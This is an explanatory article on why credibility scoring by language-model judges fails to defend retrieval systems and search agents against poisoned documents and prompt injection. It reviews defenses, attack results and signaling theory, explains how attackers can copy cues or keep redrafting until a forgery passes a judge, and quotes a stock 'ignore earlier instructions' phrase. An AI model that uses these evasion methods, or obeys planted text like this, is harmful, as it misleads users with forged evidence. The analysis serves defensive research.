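# Why judging a text's apparent credibility fails as a defense against adversarial inputs

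## What a credibility check is and whom it is meant to stop

A credibility check is a defense that some AI systems use against misleading text. Before the system relies on a document, a language model rates how reliable the document is. The system then discards poorly rated documents or gives them less weight in the final answer. Often the model sees only the document itself, so it rates *apparent credibility*, which is how reliable a text seems from its wording, format, citations and claimed source. An attacker who writes a document controls all of these features.

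Clarke, Maistro and Smucker's *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, which reports an evaluation of search systems on medical topics, includes the question "Should I apply ice to a burn?" The organizers' reference answer, which they took from a hospital system's page on treating burns, is no. Suppose a health assistant receives this question and fetches five web pages. Four advise against ice. An attacker wrote the fifth, which has a physician's name at the top, a list of references at the bottom, a careful sentence about the limits of the evidence, and the conclusion that ice speeds healing. The assistant's language model has to write one answer from all five.

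In this arrangement, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for a question and a model answers from them. In a search agent, the model also issues its own searches, reads the results, and decides whether to search again before writing an answer or a report. A credibility check adds a model judge to either system. The judge is a language model that grades or compares texts, and it gives each of the five pages a *credibility score*, a number meant to estimate how likely the page is to be free of misinformation.

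One bad page in five can make a model much less accurate. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly this arrangement on trivia questions, giving models four Wikipedia passages and one news-style piece that GPT-3.5 had written to support a wrong answer. On one standard question set, adding the false piece reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 62.5% to 28.0% for the open model Llama2-13B, and from 64.3% to 36.8% for the newer Llama3-8B. These models are small by current standards, so the size of the drop doesn't show how a leading system would perform today, but the test shows why builders wanted a way to discount the false page.

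### Truth, source and appearance

A single credibility score combines three things: whether the claim is true, who published it, and how reliable the text sounds. The fifth page about burns makes a false claim, was published by an attacker, and sounds reliable. Deng and colleagues define credibility as the probability that a document contains no misinformation, so their definition concerns the first. But a model that sees only the page can directly observe only how reliable the text sounds.

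In the TREC evaluation, assessors rated each useful document on whether it supported or discouraged the treatment, and separately on its credibility, from 0 (low) to 2 (excellent). They were not supposed to look at the reference answer. Clarke and colleagues then combined the ratings into one scale of preference. A very useful, correct document scored 12 if its credibility was excellent and 8 if it was low. An incorrect document scored −1 if its credibility was low, −2 if it was good and −3 if it was excellent. Higher credibility therefore raised a correct document's score and lowered an incorrect one's. A filter that sorted on credibility alone would remove the incorrect documents that scored −1 and keep those that scored −3.

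Even trained assessors do not cleanly separate credibility from correctness. Under the assessing guidelines of TREC (2020), from the previous year's evaluation, an assessor's opinion of a document's correctness mattered in judging its credibility, and claims against well-known medical consensus counted as not credible. An assessor who already knows how to treat a burn will mark the fifth page down for that reason, whatever its references look like. A model with the same knowledge may do the same. In both cases, the check helps only when the assessor or model already knows the answer.

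The second question is about the publisher itself, which is easy to confuse with the publisher's name. Since the early 1950s, psychologists have studied source credibility, meaning attitudes toward the person or body a message comes from, and they distinguish it from the credibility of the message. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of the source alone on 13 open-weight language models. They wrote pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and organizations that differed in one equally plausible detail, such as a date of birth. They measured the probability each model gave to each version, then attached a source to each table and measured the shift. Across the models, government agencies moved the answer most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. In 11 of the 13 models, both kinds of institution had more effect than both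 kinds of individual.

The researchers had made up all of those agencies and newspapers. The models' answers changed because of a name in the prompt, and anybody can type a name. The evidence that would settle a text's source or truth lies outside the text. For source it is *provenance*, a separately kept record of where the text came from, and for truth it is *corroboration*, support for the claim from sources that reached it independently.

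### Instructions and false evidence

An *adversarial input* is a text that an attacker writes or alters to make a model reach a particular conclusion or take a particular action. One method is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in a document in the hope that the model will follow them as if they came from its user or developer. For example, a line on the burn page might tell the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and recommend ice. The other method is false evidence, which includes no instructions. The burn page contains a false claim, and the model draws its answer from the pages it has, as its developers built it to do.

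Filters against prompt injection look for text that addresses the model or resembles a known attack phrase. A forged medical article contains neither, and credibility checks exist largely to catch what these filters miss. Researchers often study false evidence separately from injected instructions. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, for example, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave research agents misleading documents but explicitly excluded instruction attacks.

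Hidden orders and invented facts can produce different results even when the rest of the page is the same. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) built web pages that looked harmless in a browser but had extra text in parts of the code that page-reading software may pick up. In one version, this text ordered the agent to recommend a product; in the other, it stated invented facts about the product in the third person. They measured the *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the system gives the attacker's answer or takes the attacker's action. Averaged over 13 models, it was 0.3% for orders and 2.4% for invented facts. Eight models resisted both versions completely. Much of the difference came from Gemini 3 Flash, which endorsed the product on 8 of 44 questions when the page contained invented facts and on 1 when it contained orders. No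 model in this test was more susceptible to orders than to invented facts.

Grammar does not distinguish an instruction to a model from a false claim. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) attached a sentence to a Reddit search result that urged people looking for Mexican food near Austin to choose Sol Azteca, a restaurant that does not exist. The sentence uses an imperative verb but addresses diners, so a model that recommends the restaurant is relying on a false review rather than following an instruction.

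### What the attacker writes

Judging a defense requires a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. Chen and colleagues give one for search agents that fits the burn case well. The agent receives each search result as four fields: a web address, a title, a snippet (the short summary that a search engine displays under the title) and, where available, the text of the page. Attackers write all four on their own pages. Search engines may take the snippet from a description field in the page's code, so attackers can put the false claim in the snippet and keep the article neutral.

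The attacker in this model cannot change the search engine's ranking algorithm or its index. Nor can the attacker alter established domains, such as government sites, universities and Wikipedia, or the agent's system prompt (the standing instructions from its developer), memory or tools. Chen and colleagues do assume, greatly in the attacker's favor, that at least one attacker page always appears in the results for the user's question and the likely follow-up searches. They justify this by pointing out that companies doing ordinary search engine optimization already write pages to rank for a cluster of related searches.

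The TREC guidelines list the *cues* that assessors were to look for, the features a reader takes as signs of reliability. Sorting them by who controls each one shows how much of a credibility judgment depends on what the attacker controls.

| Cue in the 2020 guidelines | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Named author, credentials and qualifications | The writer of the page |
| References to medical publications or laboratory studies | The writer of the page |
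| Quality of the writing, research and organization | The writer of the page |
| Apparent purpose, such as information or marketing | The writer of the page, who can conceal a motive |
| Place of publication, such as a hospital, a government site or a large newspaper | The owner of the site |
| Agreement with medical consensus | Nobody involved; the reader has to know the consensus |

The place of publication helps only if the system gives the judge the true web address and the judge uses it. A hospital's name in the body of the page belongs in the first row.

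Even the true address can mislead, because some established sites publish whatever the public writes. Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who owns no site and just posts a comment on Reddit or edits a wiki. Such pages made up between 17% and 23% of the addresses that three open-source research agents retrieved. The team counted the planted text only when the agent's own searches returned the page it was on. In a test with 460 questions about dietary supplements and similar compounds, text promoting a nonexistent compound reached the agent 99 times, and 46 of the final reports (10% of the total) named the compound.

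404 Media reported that the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental pharmacology, banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy after companies that sell them tried to seed the forum with material for chatbots to pick up. The threat model should therefore count a site as an "established domain" only if its owners control what appears on it. The public can edit Wikipedia, which Chen and colleagues assume an attacker cannot reach.

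An *adaptive attacker* also knows that the check exists and changes the text until it passes. The threat model allows this, since the attacker is changing only their own words.

### Why builders use it anyway

The check is easy to add because it needs no access to publishers' records and no further searches, and a general-purpose model can do the rating from a written prompt. A purpose-built detector would need labeled examples of planted and ordinary posts, and Zhang and colleagues point out that no such collection exists. They also calculated that prompting a model about each retrieved text added 6 to 28 model calls per question across the three research agents, an increase of 33 to 61%. Screening only pages that the public can edit added 7 to 11%. The extra computation is noticeable but modest compared with checking every claim by fresh research.

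The score can also be added to existing systems. The method of Deng and colleagues reduces the influence of low-scoring documents inside the answering model without retraining it. When the researchers supplied perfect scores, Llama2-13B recovered from 28.0% to 59.9% on the trivia questions, close to its result without the false piece. They state that they assume good scores are available. The experiment therefore measures how much correct scores help, but doesn't test whether a judge can produce them for a page whose author wants to fool it.

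A credibility check can help against careless misinformation. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes how the small model Qwen3-8B became more inclined to accept risky treatments when it had search results, often because it had found unreliable sources such as anecdotal blogs. Such blogs tend to look unreliable, which gives the check something to detect.

An extreme example is bixonimania, an eye condition that the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team invented in 2024 and described in two blog posts and two preprints. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT all later treated it as real. The preprints thanked a colleague at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that the whole paper was made up. These were ample grounds for a credibility check to reject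 the preprints, at least when a chatbot found them through live search. The check could not have changed what a model had already learned in training.

The TREC evaluation tested search systems on ordinary web pages from an April 2019 crawl. Clarke and colleagues scored each system's ranking by how closely it matched an ideal list of helpful documents, where higher is better, and a list of the most harmful ones, where lower is better. A standard keyword search scored 0.122 for helpful documents and 0.144 for harmful ones. When a University of Waterloo team ran a keyword search over a collection curated to hold credible health pages, the scores improved to 0.164 and 0.123. Selecting for credibility therefore helped on pages whose writers had no such filter in mind. The best systems overall reached about 0.298 and 0.040, but their operators had first reworded each question to match the correct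 answer.

Forged pages can mislead a model more often than harmful pages that people have posted on the web. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 27 of the same TREC questions, in which models received one document at a time. GPT-5 answered correctly 81.6% of the time with no document and 98.7% with a helpful one. Its accuracy fell to 43.4% with a harmful page that a person had written and posted on the web, and to 2.6% with a document that a language model had written from scratch to argue for the wrong answer. This setting is harsher than the burn case because the model had no good pages to compare with the bad one. The paper also found that helpful evidence alongside the false document could preserve correct answers.

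## How defenses compute a credibility score and apply it

Deng and colleagues focused on how to use credibility scores because they considered methods for producing them well advanced but methods for using them underdeveloped. But every way of using a score carries over the mistakes of the model or program that produced it.

### Producing the score

Deng and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to score passages one at a time, telling it to rate each passage's authenticity from 0 to 10 using its "internal knowledge". Their prompt includes two worked examples. The first passage presents Albert Einstein as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics. It scores 0 in the sample analysis because Wilhelm Röntgen won that prize in 1901. The second passage describes Röntgen's prize accurately and scores 10. Both scores are based on whether the claims match remembered facts, without regard to tone, references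 or authorship.

The prompt is therefore meant to measure truth rather than apparent credibility, but this works only where the model remembers the facts. If a page is about a drug that came out after the model's training, the model has no remembered facts to check it against, and the score has to depend on how the passage reads.

The team measured how well the scores separated forged passages from true ones by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen true passage scores higher than a randomly chosen forged one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. GPT-3.5's scores reached 0.801, so a forged passage scored higher than the true one in about one pair in five.

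*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang et al., 2026) uses a similar prompt on single facts. A model breaks each document into triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934". Another model, GLM-4-Flash, checks whether the subject and object exist and whether the relation between them holds, then scores the triple from 0 to 10. This lets the system keep true statements from a document that also contains false ones. The AUC was 0.86 for whole documents but only 0.67 for triples. Part of that drop probably comes from the test counting true facts in forged documents as forgeries.

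Scorers can also use information other than a model's opinion of the text. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, developed credibility-aware generation (CAG), which sorts documents into high, medium and low credibility by relevance, date and source. With 3 for high and 1 for low, the rule is:

level after date = max(R − ⌊T / threshold⌋, 1)

credibility = min(level after date, S)

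Here R is the document's relevance to the question, T is the time between its publication and the question, and S is the reliability of its source. The brackets around the fraction mean rounding down. If news on a topic stays current for two weeks, a highly relevant article that is three weeks old drops from 3 to 2. The rule then takes the lower of this level and S, so a document from an unreliable source scores 1 however relevant and recent it is.

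The retriever, the system's search component, scores relevance by comparing the document's text with the question, so a writer can raise the score by repeating the question's terms. The date and source don't depend on the wording if the system takes them from records that the writer can't edit. In the experiments, the news articles came with publication dates, and the researchers set the source level from what they already knew. They gave articles from reputable news sites a high level and articles that a model had written for the test a low one, so a forged article could not get a higher source level. On the open web, someone has to supply the source level for each page, and Pan and colleagues leave the method to each application.

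The web address is one possible signal about a source. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) had five open-weight models rate web domains for authority and compared the ratings with PageRank, which measures a site's importance from the links other sites make to it. When a model rated several sites together, adding text from their pages usually made the ranking worse. When Qwen3-14B rated lists of ten domains, for example, adding the text lowered the correlation with PageRank from 0.73 to 0.62. But the text did help models separate sites of similar authority.

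Yao and colleagues also tested a filter that rates search results by their web addresses alone. On 120 yes/no questions with ten results each, keeping only the result with the highest-rated address raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 58.3% to 76.7%. These were ordinary search results, so the test doesn't show how the filter handles an attacker who posts on a well-known site.

A system can also score documents by how well they agree with each other. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) converts each document into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers assume that an unseen true document would lie close to most of the retrieved ones. They estimate each document's squared distance from that true document and use the inverse as its score. A lone forged page about burns should score low if its false conclusion places its vector far from the other four. The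 researchers acknowledge that the method may give the wrong documents high scores when more than half are unreliable.

Researchers are still building new credibility scorers. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) proposes an agent that checks retrieved text while the system is answering. The agent uses natural language inference, which tests whether one text supports or contradicts another, but the paper reports that some cases still require world knowledge.

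### Excluding and labeling documents

The simplest way to use a score is to exclude every document below a threshold. Deng and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, with the same mix of documents they used in their trivia test. Excluding the documents that GPT-3.5 scored below the threshold raised exact match, the share of exactly correct answers, from 16.0% to 26.6% for Llama3-8B and from 11.9% to 23.7% for Llama2-13B.

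A filter can also remove documents needed to answer the question. *CamoDocs* (2026) reports an extreme case with TrustRAG, which filters documents by grouping similar ones rather than by rating their credibility. On NeoQA, whose questions are about fictional material that a model can't know from training, TrustRAG removed 91.48% of the retrieved documents. Accuracy fell from 29.13% to 5.79%, even though there was no attack.

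Another approach keeps every document and puts its score in the prompt, but models differ in how well they use the scores. When Deng and colleagues supplied perfect scores, Llama3-8B improved from 16.0% to 29.9% on Natural Questions, while Llama2-13B improved only from 11.9% to 12.5%. On TriviaQA, Llama2-13B did worse with perfect scores (23.1%) than with none (28.0%).

To address this weakness, Pan and colleagues trained models to use the labels. They first labeled the documents in existing question sets by relevance. They then gave GPT-3.5 each question with its labeled documents and correct answer, and had it write an explanation of the answer that took the labels into account. Finally, they trained open-weight models to produce these explanations.

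They tested the models on 480 multiple-choice news questions, with up to three quarters of the supplied articles fake. When three quarters were fake, the standard Mistral-7B-Instruct model answered 20.4% of the questions correctly without credibility labels and 31.5% with them, while a Mistral model with the CAG training answered 61.3% correctly. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%.

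The training labels reflected only relevance, yet the trained models also made good use of labels for date and source. They had apparently learned to follow a label regardless of how it was assigned. This is useful when the labels are right, but it should also make the models easier to mislead with a forged page labeled "high".

Pan and colleagues argue that labeling low-credibility documents is better than discarding them because a wrongly marked document may still hold useful information. Their main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labeling, since the models that saw labels were trained and the models that saw a filtered selection were not. ChatGPT without the training scored higher with discarding on questions about recent events (76.9%, versus 67.3% with labeling), but higher with labeling on the questions with fake news (40.8%, versus 29.1% with discarding).

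### Scaling attention

Credibility-aware attention modification (CrAM), a method from Deng and colleagues, works inside the answering model. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, components called attention heads assign weights to that token and the ones before it. Each head's weights add up to one and determine how much information the head takes from each of those tokens. CrAM reduces the weights on tokens from low-scoring documents.

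It first rescales the scores with a step called min-max normalization:

s̄ᵢ = (sᵢ − min S) / (max S − min S)

In this formula, sᵢ is the score of document i and S is the set of scores for all the documents retrieved for the question. The lowest-scoring document always gets 0 and the highest always gets 1. Each token takes the value of its document, and tokens outside the documents, such as those of the question, get 1. The new attention weight on token j is then:

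a′ⱼ = aⱼ s̄ⱼ / Σₖ aₖ s̄ₖ

The original weight is aⱼ, and dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the new weights add up to one again.

CrAM adjusts only some of the attention heads. To choose them, Deng and colleagues took 100 questions for which they knew which document was false, set that document's value to 0 in one head at a time, and measured how much the probability of the wrong answer fell. CrAM adjusts the heads with the largest average drop. This selection matters a great deal for some models. With perfect credibility scores, Llama3-8B reached 36.9% on Natural Questions when CrAM adjusted the selected heads and 22.4% when it adjusted all of them. Because the other heads still process a document whose value is 0, CrAM weakens the document's influence without removing it.

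The burn question shows how the normalization behaves. Suppose the four honest pages score 9, 8, 7 and 8, and the forged page scores 3. The attacker then rewrites the forged page until it scores 9. (These scores are invented for the example.)

| Page | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest page A | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Honest page B | 8 | 0.83 | 8 | 0.5 |
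| Honest page C | 7 | 0.67 | 7 | 0 |
| Honest page D | 8 | 0.83 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Forged page | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Before the rewrite, the adjusted heads give no weight to the forged page and some weight to each of the four honest pages. Afterward, the forged page has full weight and honest page C has none, although page C's text is unchanged. The weights of pages B and D also fall because the range of scores has shrunk from six points to two.

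The defense can now do harm by giving the forged page more influence than it would have had with no credibility check. Suppose that, without the check, a head would divide its attention to the pages equally, giving each a fifth. The weights after the rewrite add up to 3, so the forged page now receives a third of the attention to the pages.

The forged page would get a nonzero weight with any score above that of the lowest-scoring honest page. With an 8 instead of a 9, its weight would be 0.5, and page C's would still be 0. Excluding pages that score below a fixed threshold, such as 5, would also let the rewritten page through, but without lowering the honest pages' weights.

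Normalization causes problems even without an attack. If the system retrieves only the four honest pages, page C scores lowest and gets 0. If all the pages have the same score, the formula divides by zero, so a working system needs an extra rule. The main experiments on CrAM always include a false document, which usually scores lowest, so the honest documents usually avoid the 0.

### Ranking single facts

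Jiang and colleagues designed ReliableRAG for questions that require several steps. One of their examples asks which cartoon character, created in 1934, the University of Oregon could use under a handshake deal with Walt Disney. A forged document claims that the deal covered Mickey Mouse, "contrary to popular belief". The system ranks the facts it has extracted by a combined score:

reliability = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility

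The best overall setting for α was 0.4, which puts slightly more weight on credibility. A model then links top-ranked facts into chains, and the answering model works from these chains. For example, one chain joins the fact that the deal covered Donald Duck to the fact that the character dates from 1934.

Because the two parts are added, a high value in one can make up for a low value in the other. Suppose both are on a scale from 0 to 1. A true fact with relevance 0.7 and credibility 0.9 has a reliability of 0.82. A false fact that addresses the question more directly might have relevance 0.9 and credibility 0.2, so its reliability is 0.48 and it ranks below the true fact. If the scorer instead gives the false fact a credibility of 0.9, its reliability is 0.90 and it ranks above the true fact. Forged text usually has high relevance because its writer aims it at the question, so keeping it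 out depends mostly on the credibility score. CAG's rule of taking the lowest level is stricter because a high level can't make up for a low one.

### Perfect scores and a model's scores

Deng et al. and Jiang et al. both tested their methods with "ideal" scores and then with scores from a model. For the ideal scores, they used their knowledge of which documents were forged to give every Wikipedia document a 10 and every forged one a 1. The table shows exact match with one forged document per question.

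| Method, question set and answering model | No forged document | Forged document, no defense | Defense with ideal scores | Defense with a model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrAM, Natural Questions, Llama2-13B | 28.9% | 11.9% | 33.6% | 25.1% |
| CrAM, Natural Questions, Llama3-8B | 33.1% | 16.0% | 36.9% | 30.7% |
| CrAM, TriviaQA, Llama2-13B | 62.5% | 28.0% | 59.9% | 56.2% |
| CrAM, TriviaQA, Llama3-8B | 64.3% | 36.8% | 64.4% | 62.2% |
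| ReliableRAG, HotpotQA, Llama3-8B | 49.9% | 19.3% | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| ReliableRAG, 2WikiMultiHopQA, Llama3-8B | 23.5% | 12.5% | 45.4% | 29.9% |
| ReliableRAG, MuSiQue, Llama3-8B | 18.9% | 3.3% | 29.1% | 19.5% |

The defenses clearly help on these tests. Even with a model's imperfect scores, exact match rises by at least 13 points in every row and at least roughly doubles in most. For a builder who expects this kind of false document, that improvement is well worth a few extra model calls.

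Replacing the ideal scores with a model's scores lowers performance by 6 to 9 points on Natural Questions and 10 to 16 points on the multi-step question sets, but by only 2 to 4 points on TriviaQA. The drop on TriviaQA is probably smaller because models can answer more of its questions without documents. Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B answered more than half of TriviaQA correctly without them, compared with about 20% of Natural Questions. If GPT-3.5 can also answer more of TriviaQA unaided, its scores will be most accurate on the questions where a model least needs documents.

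CAG shows a similar gap, although its labels are wrong about relevance rather than truth. On MuSiQue, the smaller CAG model scored 34.0% with labels from the retriever and 62.6% when the researchers marked the documents that contained the supporting evidence. Pan and colleagues conclude that label accuracy is a main limit on the method.

Some results with ideal scores are better than those with no forged document at all. In the CrAM tests, the forged articles often named the correct answer in order to deny it, for example by saying that the first physics laureate was Einstein and not Röntgen. A model that discounts the article can pick up the right answer from the denial. When Deng and colleagues replaced the correct answers in the forgeries with "xxx", the ideal-score results on Natural Questions fell from 33.6% to 29.9% for Llama2-13B and from 36.9% to 33.8% for Llama3-8B. The method still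 worked, but a real attacker has no reason to print the right answer.

Much of ReliableRAG's benefit comes from reorganizing the documents. When Jiang and colleagues removed only the step that ranks facts by relevance and credibility, exact match was 37.8% on HotpotQA, 30.1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 17.2% on MuSiQue. The full system, using credibility scores from a model, was only 2 to 3 points better on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and no better on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Ideal credibility scores helped much more.

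Plain exclusion also does well once a model supplies the scores. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, it reached 38.6% on HotpotQA, close to ReliableRAG's 40.3%. CrAM fell from 50.8% with ideal scores to 33.4% with the model's, and exclusion also beat it on the other two multi-step sets. Deng and colleagues had found the opposite on Natural Questions, where CrAM beat exclusion by 4.1 points with the same model. The normalization may explain part of the difference. Multi-step questions need facts from several documents, so accuracy falls further when an honest document has the lowest score and loses its weight.

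### How the researchers made the false documents

All three teams used a language model to write the forgeries. Deng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a logical text of under 200 words in the form of CNN news. Jiang and colleagues followed this approach with GLM-4-Flash. Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Qwen write fake news stories and tweets, sometimes by telling the model that they wanted to avoid a certain claim and asking for an example of it. The quality varied. One of the fake articles they print was meant to report that Nikki Haley had left the 2024 US presidential race, but it dismisses the reports as rumors.

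The papers describe no step in which the writing model was given a credibility score and revised the text to raise it, as an adaptive attacker would. The printed prompts for the forgeries also include no instructions to add references, credentials or careful hedging. The tests therefore measure how the defenses handle forged pages with first-draft scores, not how easily an attacker could raise a score from 3 to 9, as in the burn example.

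The forged and honest documents in CrAM's tests also differed in style. Every forgery resembled a news story, and every honest document was a Wikipedia passage. A scorer that preferred encyclopedia prose would get a good AUC on these documents, and an attacker could defeat it by writing in that style. GPT-3.5 may well have checked facts, as the prompt told it to, but the test can't show whether its scores reflected accuracy or style.

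The same model often wrote the forgeries and scored their credibility. GPT-3.5 did both in the CrAM tests, as did GLM-4-Flash in the main ReliableRAG tests. This could bias the results in either direction, since a model might overrate its own prose or might detect its own false claims. Jiang and colleagues tried other scorers in a simplified version of their system. On HotpotQA, exact match was 34.4% with GLM-4-Flash as the scorer and 41.3% with the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The newer model is also more capable, so the comparison doesn't show whether using a different model to score the forgeries helped.

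Small details of a forgery can affect how well a filter appears to work. Kumar and Sahaym (*Ranking Is Not Deciding*, 2026) surveyed 21 published evaluations of defenses against planted documents, not including CAG, CrAM or ReliableRAG. In at least 8 of them, the forged passages contained the target question word for word. The practice goes back to the code of an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, which puts the question in front of each passage. In one collection, all 500 forged texts contained the question and none of the 9,500 genuine ones did.

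Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else. The search component still retrieved 93% of them, so they could still be used in an attack. The share that got past RAGuard, a filter that examines each passage's wording and its similarity to the question, rose from 19.1% to 76.3%.

They also found that a scorer can have a high AUC and still miss most forgeries. AUC only measures whether forged documents tend to score worse than honest ones, while a filter has to use a particular cutoff score. When the researchers padded forged medical texts with shuffled words to match the length of honest ones, a scorer they had trained themselves kept an AUC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of the forgeries at its set threshold.

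A stricter threshold catches more forgeries but also removes more honest documents. Twelve of the 21 evaluations don't report how many honest documents the filter removes at the threshold it would use in practice. Those evaluations could therefore report the same detection rate for a filter that blocked the forged burn page and two of the honest ones as for one that blocked only the forgery.

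## Why a signal the attacker writes stops being evidence

A filter's error rates depend on the test documents, and an attacker can write different ones. Suppose reference lists are common on genuine medical pages and rare on forged ones. A filter that accepts pages with references will work well until forgers add them too. Probability theory shows how informative the references are before and after that change. Economists have studied the same problem since the 1970s, mostly with job applicants and sellers, and their models show which signals remain informative.

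### How a cue loses its value

A cue's worth as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(cue | honest) / P(cue | attacker)

The top is the probability that an honest document has the cue, and the bottom is the probability that an attacker's document has it. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio changes the odds that a document is honest:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio

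Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, used this relation to define favorable information. A neutral signal is equally likely whatever the truth is, so it leaves the reader's beliefs unchanged. A credibility cue is neutral if its ratio is 1, good news about the document if the ratio is above 1, and bad news if it is below 1.

Suppose a system draws on 2,000 documents, of which 100 (5%) are malicious, and accepts only those with a certain cue. The cue appears in 80% of the honest documents. The table shows what happens as attackers copy it. (All the numbers are invented.)

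| Malicious documents with the cue | Likelihood ratio | Malicious documents among those accepted | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 20 of 1,540 | 1.3% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 50 of 1,570 | 3.2% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 80 of 1,600 | 5.0% |
| 95% | 0.84 | 95 of 1,615 | 5.9% |

At first the filter cuts the malicious share of accepted documents from 5% to 1.3%. Once attackers use the cue as often as honest writers do, the share returns to 5%. When 95% of malicious documents carry the cue, the share is higher than with no filter, because the filter removes only 5 malicious documents and removes honest ones at four times the rate. In every row it rejects the same 380 honest documents, 20% of the honest total. In the last row, only 1.3% of the rejected documents are malicious, so they are safer on average than the accepted ones.

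When a system keeps fetching until it has enough documents, the share of accepted documents that are malicious matters more than their number. If a health assistant picks five accepted documents at random, the chance that at least one is malicious is about 6% before attackers copy the cue and 26% afterward, compared with 23% with no filter.

A defender who noticed the change could treat the cue as suspicious, but attackers would then use it less. Their safest choice is to match the honest rate of 80%, where the cue gives no information.

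Scientific writing shows that a cue to quality can reverse even when nobody is attacking. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2.1 million preprints and found that the use of language models had reversed the relationship between complex writing and a paper's quality. The result was an influx of manuscripts with complex language and weak substance.

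Adding more cues doesn't solve the problem if attackers can copy those too. Suppose a judge looks for three cues, each four times as common in honest documents as in attackers' documents, and the cues occur independently within each group. At those rates, the odds that a document with all three is honest are 1,216 to 1. If attackers start using each cue 95% of the time, the odds fall to about 11 to 1. A judge that still relies on the old ratios will be much more overconfident with three cues than with one.

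### Drafting until one version passes

Attackers don't need to know which cues a judge responds to. They can write several versions of a page and use one that passes. If a single draft passes with probability p, and drafts pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n drafts passes is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each draft of a forgery independently has a 9% chance of passing the filter, an attacker who tries 20 drafts has a 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%, chance of getting at least one through. Testing the filter on one draft of each forgery would not reveal this, because the filter would block 91% of them.

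If 80% of honest documents pass, an honest document is about 9 times as likely to pass as a malicious one when the attacker writes a single draft, but only 0.94 times as likely when the attacker submits the best of 20. If 5% of all documents are malicious, this raises the malicious share of accepted documents from 0.6% to 5.3%. The text of an accepted document doesn't show how many rejected drafts came before it.

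A stricter threshold means the attacker needs more drafts. If only 1% pass, the attacker needs 189 drafts for the same 85% chance of getting at least one through. But a language model can write 189 short articles cheaply, while honest authors typically write one version and don't know that a filter exists.

This kind of selection is less of a problem when the reader can correct for it. Milgrom described a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product and a buyer who can take in only k of them. In equilibrium, the salesman shows the k most favorable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This works because the buyer knows N. A credibility judge doesn't know how many drafts an attacker wrote. The drafts also aren't data about the world, so twenty versions of an article on ice and burns contain no more evidence about burns than one.

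To choose among drafts, the attacker needs a way to score them. A copy of the judge is ideal, but a similar model with a similar prompt may be good enough. An attacker who sees scores can also do better by revising the best draft so far than by writing each draft independently.

### Statements that cost nothing

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that cost nothing to make and that the listener can't verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled a sender who knows something a receiver doesn't. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. The closer the two sides' preferences are, the more the receiver can learn. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum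 to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem holds.

In a standard example, a remedy's effectiveness is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a website owner who knows the true value wants readers to believe it is 0.1 higher. Readers want an accurate estimate, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the readers' estimate and the one that side wants. The owner can credibly convey only whether the value is above or below 0.3. Readers then estimate 0.65 or 0.15, the middle of each range. An owner whose remedy is at exactly 0.3 wants readers to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates. Owners above 0.3 prefer the higher estimate and owners below it prefer the lower one, so nobody gains by lying. If owners want to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, every cutoff gives some of them a reason to lie,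 and readers can learn nothing from what the owner writes.

An attacker who wants people to put ice on burns has no interest in accuracy. If wording that anyone could write made readers trust honest pages more, the attacker would use it too. Economists call the result a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and receivers ignore them.

The theory assumes that receivers understand the sender's motives. A model judge that keeps rewarding confident prose or a list of references does not behave like those receivers, and an attacker can exploit this.

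### Signals that cost something

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) argued that because every applicant wants to seem able, a signal helps employers tell applicants apart only if it is harder for the less able ones to acquire.

In the article's main example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level y* and 1 to everyone else.

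- Less productive workers don't bother if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1.
- More productive workers get the education if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2.

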